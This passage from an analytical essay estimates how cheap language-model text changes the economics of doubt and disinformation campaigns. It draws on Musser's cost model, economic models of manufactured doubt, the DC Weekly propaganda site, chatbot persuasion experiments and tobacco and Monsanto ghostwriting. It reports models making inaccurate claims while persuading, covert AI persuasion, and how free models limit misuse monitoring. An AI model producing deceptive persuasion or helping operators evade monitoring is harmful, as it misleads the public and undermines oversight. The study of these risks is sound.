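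(w/(αL) + IC)/p < w/L

Since IC is small compared with wages, this condition is roughly α × p > 1. Someone who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. On average, the language model started to save money when about 25 per cent of its output was usable, with a 95 per cent interval of 12 to 51 per cent. Almost all of that spread came from uncertainty about α.

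In the middle of Musser's ranges, a handwritten post costs 36 cents and a reviewed draft about 7 cents. If three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs 9.4 cents, a saving of 74 per cent. Averaged over all the random draws, the saving was 67 per cent at that success rate and about 70 per cent for a highly reliable model. Musser estimated that an operation of 10 million posts would save $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

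Russian wages are far below what American public relations firms pay, but this hardly affects the percentage saved, because w appears on both sides of the inequality. Differences in review time matter more. A lawyer checking a scientific critique has to read it closely and look up its sources, which might take half as long as writing it. If α is 2 and three in four drafts are usable, the saving drops to about a third.

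These percentages apply only to the cost of content. If text is 10 per cent of a campaign's budget, cutting the cost of text by 70 per cent saves 7 per cent of the total. The same budget then buys 1.08 times as much campaign, if the mix of text and everything else stays the same. Across the archival range of text shares, the saving is 3.5 to 23 per cent of the total, and the same budget buys 1.04 to 1.30 times as much campaign.

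A 70 per cent saving also means that k is about 3.3 rather than 1,000. The difference matters most when text can easily replace other inputs. With a text share of 10 per cent and an elasticity of two, the multiple is 1.23 instead of 101. Even if someone reviewed ten times as fast as they wrote and every draft was usable, k would be 10 and the multiple 1.9. Very large gains therefore require both that text easily replaces other inputs and that nobody reads most of it before it goes out.

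Musser also found full automation cheaper than human writing in every case, but thought it unlikely for most campaigns because they need consistent posts of reasonable quality. It could suit an operation that only wants to distract people, but a company trying to look scientifically respectable has more to lose from an absurd letter.

Even in online operations, writing is not necessarily the main expense. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. A 2014 press estimate, which Musser used to check wages, put the annual budget of Russia's Internet Research Agency at $10 million, half of it for cash payments, probably to its 600 staff. If all 600 had only written, text would have made up 50 per cent of the budget, and a 70 per cent saving on text would have bought 1.54 times as much activity for the same money.

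### What a letter costs now

Musser used prices from early 2023, when OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output from its best model, GPT-4. The best models now cost $40, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list (for GPT-6.2 Astra) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Prices of cheap models have fallen much further. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by about 80 per cent, to $1.20, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI now charges 50 cents for that model's successor, GPT-6 Luna.

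At the ratio of words to tokens in Anthropic's *Pricing* documentation, a 500-word letter takes about 667 tokens.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of a 500-word letter | Letters per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 | 4 cents | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 2.7 cents | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | 0.67 cents | 150 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 0.033 cents | 3,000 |

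The real bill would be somewhat higher. If the sponsor supplied 3,000 words of background, reading them would cost another 3.2 cents on Astra, more than writing the letter. Some providers also charge for the reasoning a model produces before it answers, and reasoning ten times as long as the letter would add 27 cents. Even with these extras, the sums are tiny. Writing as many words as the whole ICE campaign used would cost 53 cents on Astra.

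At a dollar a word, the rate used in the earlier estimate for ICE, a professional's letter costs $500. The thousandfold fall in the first table would reduce that to 50 cents, which would pay for about eighteen drafts on Astra but not for anyone to read them. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spent fifteen minutes checking the letter, the letter would cost about $15, and k would be 33. With a text share of 10 per cent, the multiple would still be 1.11 at fixed proportions, but at an elasticity of two it would be 4.2 instead of 101.

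Further cuts in token prices would therefore save little for a campaign that checks its text. If the language model in Musser's calculation were free, the saving in the middle of the ranges would rise only from 74 to 78 per cent. Faster review or fewer rejected drafts would help more, and both depend on the quality of the generated text rather than its price.

### What doubt is worth to a sponsor

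The formulas above take the sponsor's budget as given. Economists who model manufactured doubt ask instead how much a sponsor would choose to spend.

*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models an industry whose pollution may be harmful and a government that regulates according to what citizens believe. Scientists run studies and update their beliefs about the harm. The industry can pay a fixed cost for each report that finds no harm, and citizens mistake these reports for independent studies. Each report divides the odds that citizens give to harm by the same factor. In the paper's main illustration, a study gives the right answer 64.7 per cent of the time, so the factor is 0.647/0.353, or 1.83.

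With the costs and benefits chosen for that illustration, the industry does best by keeping public belief in harm at 30 per cent. It does nothing while scientists are less convinced than that. When scientists are 90 per cent sure of harm (odds of 9 to 1), the industry needs about five reports to bring citizens down to 30 per cent. At 97 per cent it needs about seven. Above 97 per cent it gives up, because moving the public that far costs more than the lighter regulation is worth. Spending on doubt therefore rises as the science becomes clearer and then suddenly stops. Bramoullé and Orset point out that this fits the abrupt reversals in industry positions on tobacco and climate change.

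If reports are too expensive, the industry never campaigns. Below that ceiling, cheaper reports widen the range of scientific opinion over which a campaign is worthwhile. A second illustration in the paper gives an idea of the size of this effect. In it, a study is right only 61.1 per cent of the time, and the industry campaigns while scientists are between 40 and 87 per cent sure, instead of between 30 and 97. In this model, less convincing reports have the same effect as more expensive ones, and the difference between the two illustrations is equivalent to a 34 per cent rise in the cost of a report. A fall of about a quarter in the cost would therefore widen the range from 40–87 per cent to 30–97 per cent. Free text could lower the cost that much only if writing made up about a quarter of the cost of a report that passes for science. If writing is a tenth of the cost, the range would widen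 by less.

Shapiro (2016), in *Special Interests and the Media*, explains how a sponsor can profit from doubt even when journalists know the facts. Readers value reporters who are independent of interest groups, and the safest way for journalists to look independent is to report both sides. When all the evidence favours one side, a sponsor on the other side can pay to produce a claim that readers cannot tell from a fact, which gives journalists a second side to report. Readers learn nothing from the balanced report, and policy ends up halfway between the two sides' preferences instead of at the outcome the sponsor likes least.

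Suppose the claim costs the sponsor c, and getting its way completely is worth v. The balanced report is worth half of v. If nearly all journalists behave like this, the sponsor pays for the claim whenever c is less than v/2. Shapiro describes c as the cost of new research or of finding an expert with credentials who will support the sponsor, so writing is probably a small part of it. If writing is a tenth of c and becomes free, the smallest v that justifies a campaign falls from 2c to 1.8c, where c is the original cost. A sponsor with a v of 1.9c would start campaigning, while one with a v of 100c was already campaigning and would save a little money without changing what readers learn.

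Shapiro also finds that policy is more distorted on issues where the evidence is more likely to be clear, because the losing side then has more reason to interfere. Bramoullé and Orset likewise find that spending rises with scientific certainty, but Shapiro's model has no point at which the sponsor gives up. Shapiro concedes that this goes too far, since for a wide range of parameter values the public in the model never learns anything, whereas Americans did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer.

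Both models assume that the public cannot tell purchased evidence from the rest, and so that the sponsor already has credible names and a way to hide its involvement. Creating a credible source is itself difficult. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020), in *Merchants of doubt*, model a sponsor that sets up a think tank to oppose a campaigning group. They find that the think tank acts as a possible radical rather than a credible moderate, and cannot always achieve what an ideal persuader could.

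The kind of regulation also affects the sponsor's incentives. *Manufacturing doubt* (2018), the later journal version of Bramoullé and Orset's paper, identifies a condition under which an industry spends more on doubt when it faces a tax on emissions than when the government limits emissions directly.

### Fixed costs, small campaigns and rivals

Much of a campaign's writing is a one-off cost, so the gain from cheap text shrinks as the campaign grows. The fixed-proportions formula leaves this out because it assumes that a campaign twice the size needs twice the text. If ICE had spent four times as much on radio and newspapers, the multiple on the high estimate would have been 1.22 instead of 1.49.

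Other one-off costs have the opposite effect. ICE could have bought more radio time without paying for more surveys or focus groups. If it had spent its whole saving on radio time and newspaper space, it could have bought 16 per cent more on the low estimate of text spending and more than twice as much on the high one. The formula gives only 5 and 49 per cent. But influence would not have grown in proportion to advertising, because the organizers already expected to reach nearly every adult in their target age group dozens of times.

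Language models can also bring fixed costs. An operator who worries that the company behind a commercial model will detect misuse can adapt a free model and run it privately. Musser estimated that spending $600 on this would pay off only after about 130,000 posts, and that training a new model for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million. A doubt campaign that needs a few hundred documents would fall far short of either number. Free models still limit what monitoring can achieve. Without them, an operator would go back to human writers if monitoring detected misuse in about 4 per cent of outputs. With a slightly worse free model available, monitoring could add at most $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, a quarter of what the operator saves by using a language model.

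The largest omission is campaigns that nobody has run. The text shares above all come from sponsors that could pay for professionals and advertising. A retired scientist with a popular newsletter, or a trade association with a large mailing list, already has a reputation and an audience. For them, writing might be 90 per cent of the cost, and a thousandfold fall in its price would let them do 9.9 times as much on the same budget.

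Cheaper text also makes some new campaigns worthwhile, because a sponsor will run a campaign if the expected gain exceeds the cost. If text is a tenth of the cost and becomes free, the only campaigns added are those with an expected gain between 90 and 100 per cent of the old cost. If text is nine tenths of the cost, the range is 10 to 100 per cent. The number of new campaigns depends on how many potential sponsors have expected gains in that range, which can't be estimated from the archives because they mostly cover large companies. A multiple of 1.11 could therefore be right for the Tobacco Institute and still be far too low for the growth of doubt campaigns overall.

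Finally, opponents can buy the same cheap text. If health charities and government agencies expand their output by the same proportion as the sponsors, the balance stays the same. Some might expand more, since a small charity that spends half its budget on writing staff could nearly double its output. But in Shapiro's model only the side without the facts buys claims. The other side already has the evidence, and more text from it would not stop a journalist from reporting both views. Bramoullé and Orset think competition from an environmental lobby would probably push the industry to spend more on doubt, but could also make it give up earlier, when scientists were less certain.

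Cheap text will also make other inputs more expensive if many organizations use it to compete for the same reporters, experts and advertising space. If a campaign uses its inputs in fixed proportions and text makes up 10 per cent of its costs, an 11 per cent rise in the cost of everything else would cancel the whole saving from free text. At a text share of 5 per cent, a rise of just over 5 per cent would be enough, and at 33 per cent the rise would have to be 49 per cent.

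## Drafting, monitoring and tailoring messages with language models

To produce a campaign's text, staff watched the press and scientific journals, summarized what they read, drafted material, adapted it to different audiences and answered people who responded. How much a language model saves on each job depends on how much checking its work needs, which varies widely between jobs.

### The writing tasks one by one

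Watching the press for a briefing like Hill & Knowlton's of 1963 took a lot of reading, most of which a model can now do. Scoring a thousand 800-word news articles for relevance costs about $8.50 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone still has to sample the low-scoring articles to check whether the model missed an important one. Monitoring published news also would not have caught everything in the 1963 briefing, which covered an article that *Life* magazine was still planning. The firm probably heard about it from a contact.

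Summaries were mostly for the sponsors, who needed them to be accurate. A model can reduce a thirty-page paper to one page in seconds. The likely mistakes are a dropped qualification or a wrong figure, which are hard to spot because the summary still reads well. A careful sponsor would have someone check the summary against the paper before a lawyer relied on it or a spokesman repeated it.

The labour saving looks largest in drafting. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week during the 2016 US election. If a piece averaged 100 words, Astra would write a week's output for about $5. But each person published only two or three pieces a week, which would take well under an hour at the writing speeds that Musser used.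 The staff must have spent most of their time on other things, such as running 470 pages, accounts and groups, or on content that the count leaves out. Cheap drafting still helps newcomers. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, who heads investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, said that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services.

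Adapting a text used to mean small changes, as when ICE's organizers replaced "Minneapolis" with "Kentucky". A model can rewrite the whole advertisement for each town, translate it or simplify it. It can also reword one message hundreds of times. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the older "CopyPasta" practice of posting identical messages from many accounts, which exploits people's tendency to believe claims they have seen before. Rewording keeps the repetition but makes it harder to notice. It can also change the claim, though, and few reviewers would read hundreds of versions.

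ICE sent the same packet to everyone who wrote or telephoned, whereas a model can answer each letter individually. A model can also hold a live conversation, which a campaign in the 1990s could have afforded to do with only a few people. A reviewer can read letters before they go out, but reviewing each reply in a live conversation would make the other person wait.

### A propaganda site that switched to generated text

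The best evidence from a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Though not a doubt campaign, the operation required much of the same writing. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied it because the operators changed their method on a known date. Until 20 September 2023 they copied stories word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on they had a model rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day of the new method included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

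Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything the site published and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times that of the site's busier months before it. They chose this baseline because the operators had slowed down sharply in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out that something else changed at the same time.

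An increase of 2.4 times is modest for text that had become almost free, but the copied text the operators used before the switch had also cost them almost nothing. The model mainly gave them a wider choice of material, because they could now take a mainstream article and have the model add the slant instead of relying on outlets whose slant already suited them. The model sometimes left notes about its instructions in the published text, and one described an article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine". Other notes showed that the operators also used a model to score source articles for importance. These leaks are good evidence of how the site worked and show that nobody was reading the articles carefully before publication.

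The mix of topics also changed. Wack and colleagues used a text classifier to score how strongly articles from June and October 2023 matched each topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The war that began in Israel on 7 October explains some of this, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They also report that topic diversity, which is zero when an article sticks to one topic and rises as it covers more, increased from 0.29 to 0.45. This figure is an average of scores for individual articles, so it is better evidence that single articles became more mixed than that the site as a whole did.

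To test persuasiveness, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. People who had read an article agreed with its main claim substantially more than people who had not. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the generated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. On this subject at least, the generated text was about as persuasive as the work of professional partisan writers.

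The greatest successes of the site, DC Weekly, came from more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories that its operators laundered through it. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. The rewritten news articles served mainly to make the site look real, which gave the campaign some of the credibility it would otherwise have had to borrow from an established outlet. The site was also easy to rebuild. After the BBC exposed it in December 2023, the operators quickly set up several similar sites.

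### How persuasive generated text is

In the largest experiments so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues and produced 76,977 responses. The published version reports 42,357 participants, so many must have taken part more than once.

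On average, a conversation with a model moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message instead. Messages written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and those by GPT-4.5 by 6.9 points, while conversations with the same models moved it 2.9 and 3.6 points further. A short text of the kind campaigns have long printed therefore produced about two thirds of the effect.

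The models persuaded best when they supplied many factual claims. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. To check the claims, the researchers had a model with web search rate 466,769 of them, and they tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent as accurate. However, the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For GPT-4o's March 2025 version, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the instructions to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of settings, the models made 22 claims per conversation and 30 per cent were inaccurate, which is six or seven inaccurate claims. Across all settings, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation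 and 16 per cent were inaccurate, which is about one.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A doubt campaign could therefore expect many true but one-sided claims to work about as well, and these would be much harder to fault. Checking that they are true would take a lot of labor, though. At three minutes per claim, a person would need over an hour to check a conversation containing 22 claims.

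A study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Support moved 2 to 3 points towards the model's candidate on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". According to AEI, a Washington think tank, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points after talking to the pro-Harris model, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, the shift was about 10 points.

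Supplying facts was again among the most effective strategies, though some of the claims presented as facts were again false. In all three countries, the models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stay factual. Effects were also large, in double digits, for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs. People probably have weaker opinions about such a measure than about Donald Trump. If so, doubt about an unfamiliar chemical would be easier to create than doubt about smoking.

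Earlier studies mostly compared single messages. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to write articles on the same topics as real propaganda and at similar lengths. Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) summarizes the finding that foreign actors could use such a model to write persuasive propaganda. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found in three experiments with 4,829 people that generated messages changed attitudes even on polarized subjects such as a carbon tax. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 720 messages from 24 models and found that persuasiveness improved less and less as models grew larger. *A Meta-Analysis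 of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear overall difference between models and people, but wide variation between settings.

Newer models have since become more persuasive than skilled people, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The models moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After practising against the model that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points.

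The models' advantage came from the volume of text, so cheap generation here increases persuasion as well as saving money. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could barely tell when a conversation contained more false claims.

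A sponsor that checked live replies would lose much of this advantage. Reading 294 words alone takes more than a minute, which would bring the model close to the debaters' pace. The experiment changed length and delay together, so it is unknown how much of the advantage the delay alone would remove.

Changing opinions also differs from getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and those instructed to use facts about the issue got the fewest. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the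 cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among those who did not. A campaign that wants letters to a regulator therefore mainly needs to mobilize sympathizers, while one that wants to spread doubt has to reach people who accept the finding.

These results may not fully apply to doubt campaigns, because the experiments concerned policies, candidates and charitable causes. Doubt could be easier to produce than support, since the reader only has to become less sure. But a sponsor would probably have to look neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

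### What tailoring adds

Many people expected personal data to make generated text much more persuasive. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for which Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. According to the summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and its odds of persuading were 81.2 per cent higher than those of a human debater without such information. Because that comparison varies both the persuader and the access to personal information, it cannot show how much the information contributed.

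Studies that isolate tailoring find much smaller effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods, including training models on nine pieces of demographic and political information about each person. Together the methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none added more than one point on its own. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly better than one generic message. The question remained unsettled in 2026, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies on both sides. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a sponsor with poor data could do better with a generic message.

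Models do not seem to need to understand their listeners well to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports three experiments with OpenAI's o3. When the target was a rational computer program and o3 had to work out its state of mind, o3 did no better than chance. It persuaded real people 66 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for human persuaders. It also disclosed more information than the human persuaders, which fits the finding that volume matters most.

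Choosing an audience is a separate task from wording a message, and the experiments on tailoring do not show whether a model could replace the surveys and focus groups that ICE used to find its audiences.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Researchers usually pay participants for their attention. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compares four models with campaign videos, participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page before moving on. A campaign cannot make people read its messages, and those who do also see messages from the other side.

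Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it. To study acceptance, they compared Claude models with videos in two experiments with about 10,400 people. In the first, a conversation moved opinion on college fees for illegal immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video by a teacher moved it by 0.35. After five weeks the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In the second experiment, the model was also no better than the videos, which were ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

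To study the first step, they advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages. When they offered no payment, each conversation cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents went on running the model. They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how well their results for video would carry over to real YouTube advertising. The median estimate was that the real effect would be 14 per cent as large, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. At 14 per cent, the average shift of 9.4 points in the British experiments would fall to 1.3 points, though this is only a rough guide because the experts were judging videos, not conversations.

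Effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would have to repeat the conversation to keep the effect, and it would need the person's attention each time.

The closest field test of sustained persuasion is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota in the summer of 2026, and 4,423 enrolled, about one in 1,100. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on the researchers' platform. Eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly changed their political views. The volunteers were more politically engaged than other voters and may have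 had firmer opinions, so the result could understate the effect on undecided people.

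## Scientific names and journal publications

Tobacco companies employed plenty of people who could write a letter to a medical journal, but they paid outside scientists to sign such letters because readers would have discounted one from a cigarette company. A language model has no degree, academic position or reputation. Cheap text therefore helps a sponsor here only if much of the scientist's fee was for writing, or if generated text can pass for the work of a respected scientist.

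### The letters on secondhand smoke

In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report that linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. The tobacco industry paid 13 scientists more than $156,000 for letters and manuscripts against this report and similar findings, an average of about $12,000 each, or $27,000 in 2026 prices. The Saint Paul Pioneer Press found the payments in records from the Minnesota lawsuit. The Associated Press' *Tobacco industry paid thousands to scientists to criticize EPA report* and the Orange County Register's *Big Tobacco Paid For Debunking* (1998) relayed its story to other readers.

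The best-documented payment is $10,000 (about $23,000 in 2026 prices) from the Tobacco Institute to Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at American University in Washington. Epidemiologists knew his name well because he had helped devise one of their standard statistical tests. In 1992 JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published a study linking secondhand smoke to cancer in non-smokers, and in 1993 it printed Mantel's letter criticizing the study. A small note at the bottom of the letter disclosed that the Tobacco Institute had supported the analyses, without giving the amount.

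Two law firms, Covington & Burling and Shook, Hardy & Bacon, handled the project, which Jim Repace, a former EPA policy analyst, called "a propaganda machine being run by lawyers". Their lawyers edited some of the letters before publication, and the Associated Press reported "some evidence" that the firms wrote others for scientists to sign. Editors at some of the journals knew that some authors had ties to the tobacco industry, but not that the industry had paid them thousands of dollars to write.

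Mantel gave a different account. He told the Pioneer Press that the industry had never hired him, though it occasionally called on him to respond to articles, and that he would have written to the editor about any article he found unsuitable. If so, the Tobacco Institute found a prominent sceptic and paid for his existing views to appear in print. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) discusses a broader form of this practice, called industrial selection. A company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes, so that they can publish more and train more students. Sincere sceptics are especially useful because they can defend their views under questioning. But few people have both the credentials and the opinion, and generating more text does not increase their number.

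The press accounts do not connect any of the letters to a particular decision. A letter disputing a published study could still be useful later, for example to a lobbyist who wanted to show a city council that scientists disagreed.

### What the $10,000 paid for

A 500-word letter at a dollar a word, the rate used earlier for ICE, comes to $500, or 5 per cent of Mantel's fee. The other $9,500 paid for some mixture of statistical analysis and the use of his name, and the records do not separate the two. If Mantel spent 40 hours on the analysis, and an unknown statistician would have charged $100 an hour, the analysis was worth $4,000 and his name $5,500. At 95 hours, the analysis would account for the full $9,500 and his name would have cost nothing. If someone else did the analysis and Mantel only signed, his name would have cost nearly the whole $10,000.

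The wording of JAMA's note suggests that Mantel did real analytical work, but a sponsor would have preferred that wording whether or not he did. The industry also paid scientists different amounts. Differences in reputation or length could explain this, since some of them wrote whole manuscripts. The payments also exclude the law firms' fees, so each letter cost the industry more than its author received.

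The split matters more now that language models can do much of the analysis as well as the writing. If only the text becomes free, the sponsor still pays $9,500 for Mantel's letter. If the analysis becomes free too, the price in the 40-hour example falls to $5,500, and the same money buys 1.8 times as many letters. After that, the price could fall further only if the scientist's name cost less.

In February 2015 an employee of Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, considered having company staff write a scientific review for outside experts to sign. In an email quoted by California Insider, the employee warned that involving experts from every major field would be expensive. Monsanto could be "keeping the cost down by us doing the writing", and the experts "would just edit & sign their names". Evidently an expert's signature cost less than an expert's writing, and staff time cost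 even less. Any company with competent writers could save money this way long before language models existed, so a model reduces only the time staff spend on the writing.

### Ghostwriting as a business

Ghostwriting is publishing a text under the name of someone who did not write it. Often the sponsor wrote it. Drug companies turned ghostwriting into an industry. According to *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, company-financed writers typically produce the article, and academics who contributed little or nothing appear as its authors. Documented cases include articles on the painkiller rofecoxib and the antidepressant paroxetine. *Biomedical Research and Corporate Interests* adds that companies choose these academics for their influence on prescribing doctors and pay them to sign. A survey completed in 2001 counted 182 medical communication companies in the United States. Unlike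 doubt campaigns, most of their work aimed to promote drugs, though some articles attacked competing products.

The firm DesignWrite worked for the drug company Wyeth on hormone treatments between 1996 and 2004. It told Wyeth that clinicians relied heavily on journal articles for credible information about products. On its website, quoted in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, DesignWrite said that over 12 years it had planned, created or managed 500 clinical papers, a thousand abstracts and posters, more than 200 symposia and over 10,000 speakers' events. GPT-6.2 Astra could write 500 papers of 5,000 words each for about $130, but Wyeth would still have needed clinical data, academics willing to be named as authors and an audience of doctors.

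Tobacco companies also commissioned whole articles. A 2001 paper in a respected pediatric epidemiology journal discounted the link between secondhand smoke and sudden infant death. Philip Morris had commissioned it, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry pays scientists to challenge secondhand smoke's link to infant death* (2005). An earlier project was a response to an influential 1981 Japanese study that had linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. According to research by Mi-Kyung Hong and Lisa Bero, cited by Rampton in PR Watch, the industry wanted a peer-reviewed article it could use as "a public relations tool". The published paper disclosed the tobacco funding, but not that an industry scientist, an industry consultant and Covington & Burling had made key decisions about its methods.

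### The glyphosate review

In the 2015 email, the Monsanto employee cited a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro as a precedent. The review concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, posed no health risk to people at typical exposures. Emails that surfaced in court in 2017 revealed Monsanto's part in the review. The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted it only in December 2025.

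The retraction notice gave several reasons besides ghostwriting. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the pesticide industry, quotes the journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg. He wrote that the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term toxicity and cancer studies available at the time. Some of the authors might also have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto.

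Official bodies kept using the review after its origins were public. New Zealand's health service cited it in a 2024 guideline on agricultural spray drift to support a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity. Researchers who requested the retraction in July 2025 were surprised to be the first to ask, according to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. The ghostwritten review stayed in the literature that long largely because of the names signed to it.

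It is harder to say how much the review changed official decisions. The EPA told The New Lede that its next glyphosate assessment would not rely on the paper and that it was reviewing more than 6,000 studies (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). Excluding one of them may not change the agency's conclusion.

Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its retraction of the review. Two more glyphosate papers came under investigation in 2026, and their authors stand by the work and deny any ghostwriting, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Whether glyphosate causes cancer is also still contested. The review is therefore better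 evidence of how scientists' signatures can help a company's text than of a campaign against an established finding.

### Doctors as witnesses

Expert testimony costs much more than a letter. Stanford Medicine (2015) describes a study of six ear, nose and throat specialists whom tobacco companies paid as expert witnesses between 2009 and 2014 in lawsuits brought by smokers with head and neck cancers. The doctors testified that other exposures, such as cleaning solvents, salted fish or mouthwash, were more likely causes than years of heavy smoking. One said he was paid $100,000 for a single case ($140,000 to $150,000 in 2026 prices), about six times what Mantel received for the letter.

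Another of the six admitted that tobacco company lawyers had written her opinion and she had then approved it. The companies already had the text but still needed a board-certified doctor to endorse it. The fee also covers preparation, the doctor's time in court and the risk to a reputation under cross-examination, none of which a language model can take over. Judges and juries have to decide on the evidence in front of them, so a paid expert's name influences decisions more directly in court than in a journal.

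### Sharing only the convenient studies

A sponsor can also use the names of scientists it doesn't pay. In selective sharing, it publicizes only the genuine studies that favour its side. The tobacco industry did this from the start. In 1954 its research committee sent a pamphlet emphasizing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

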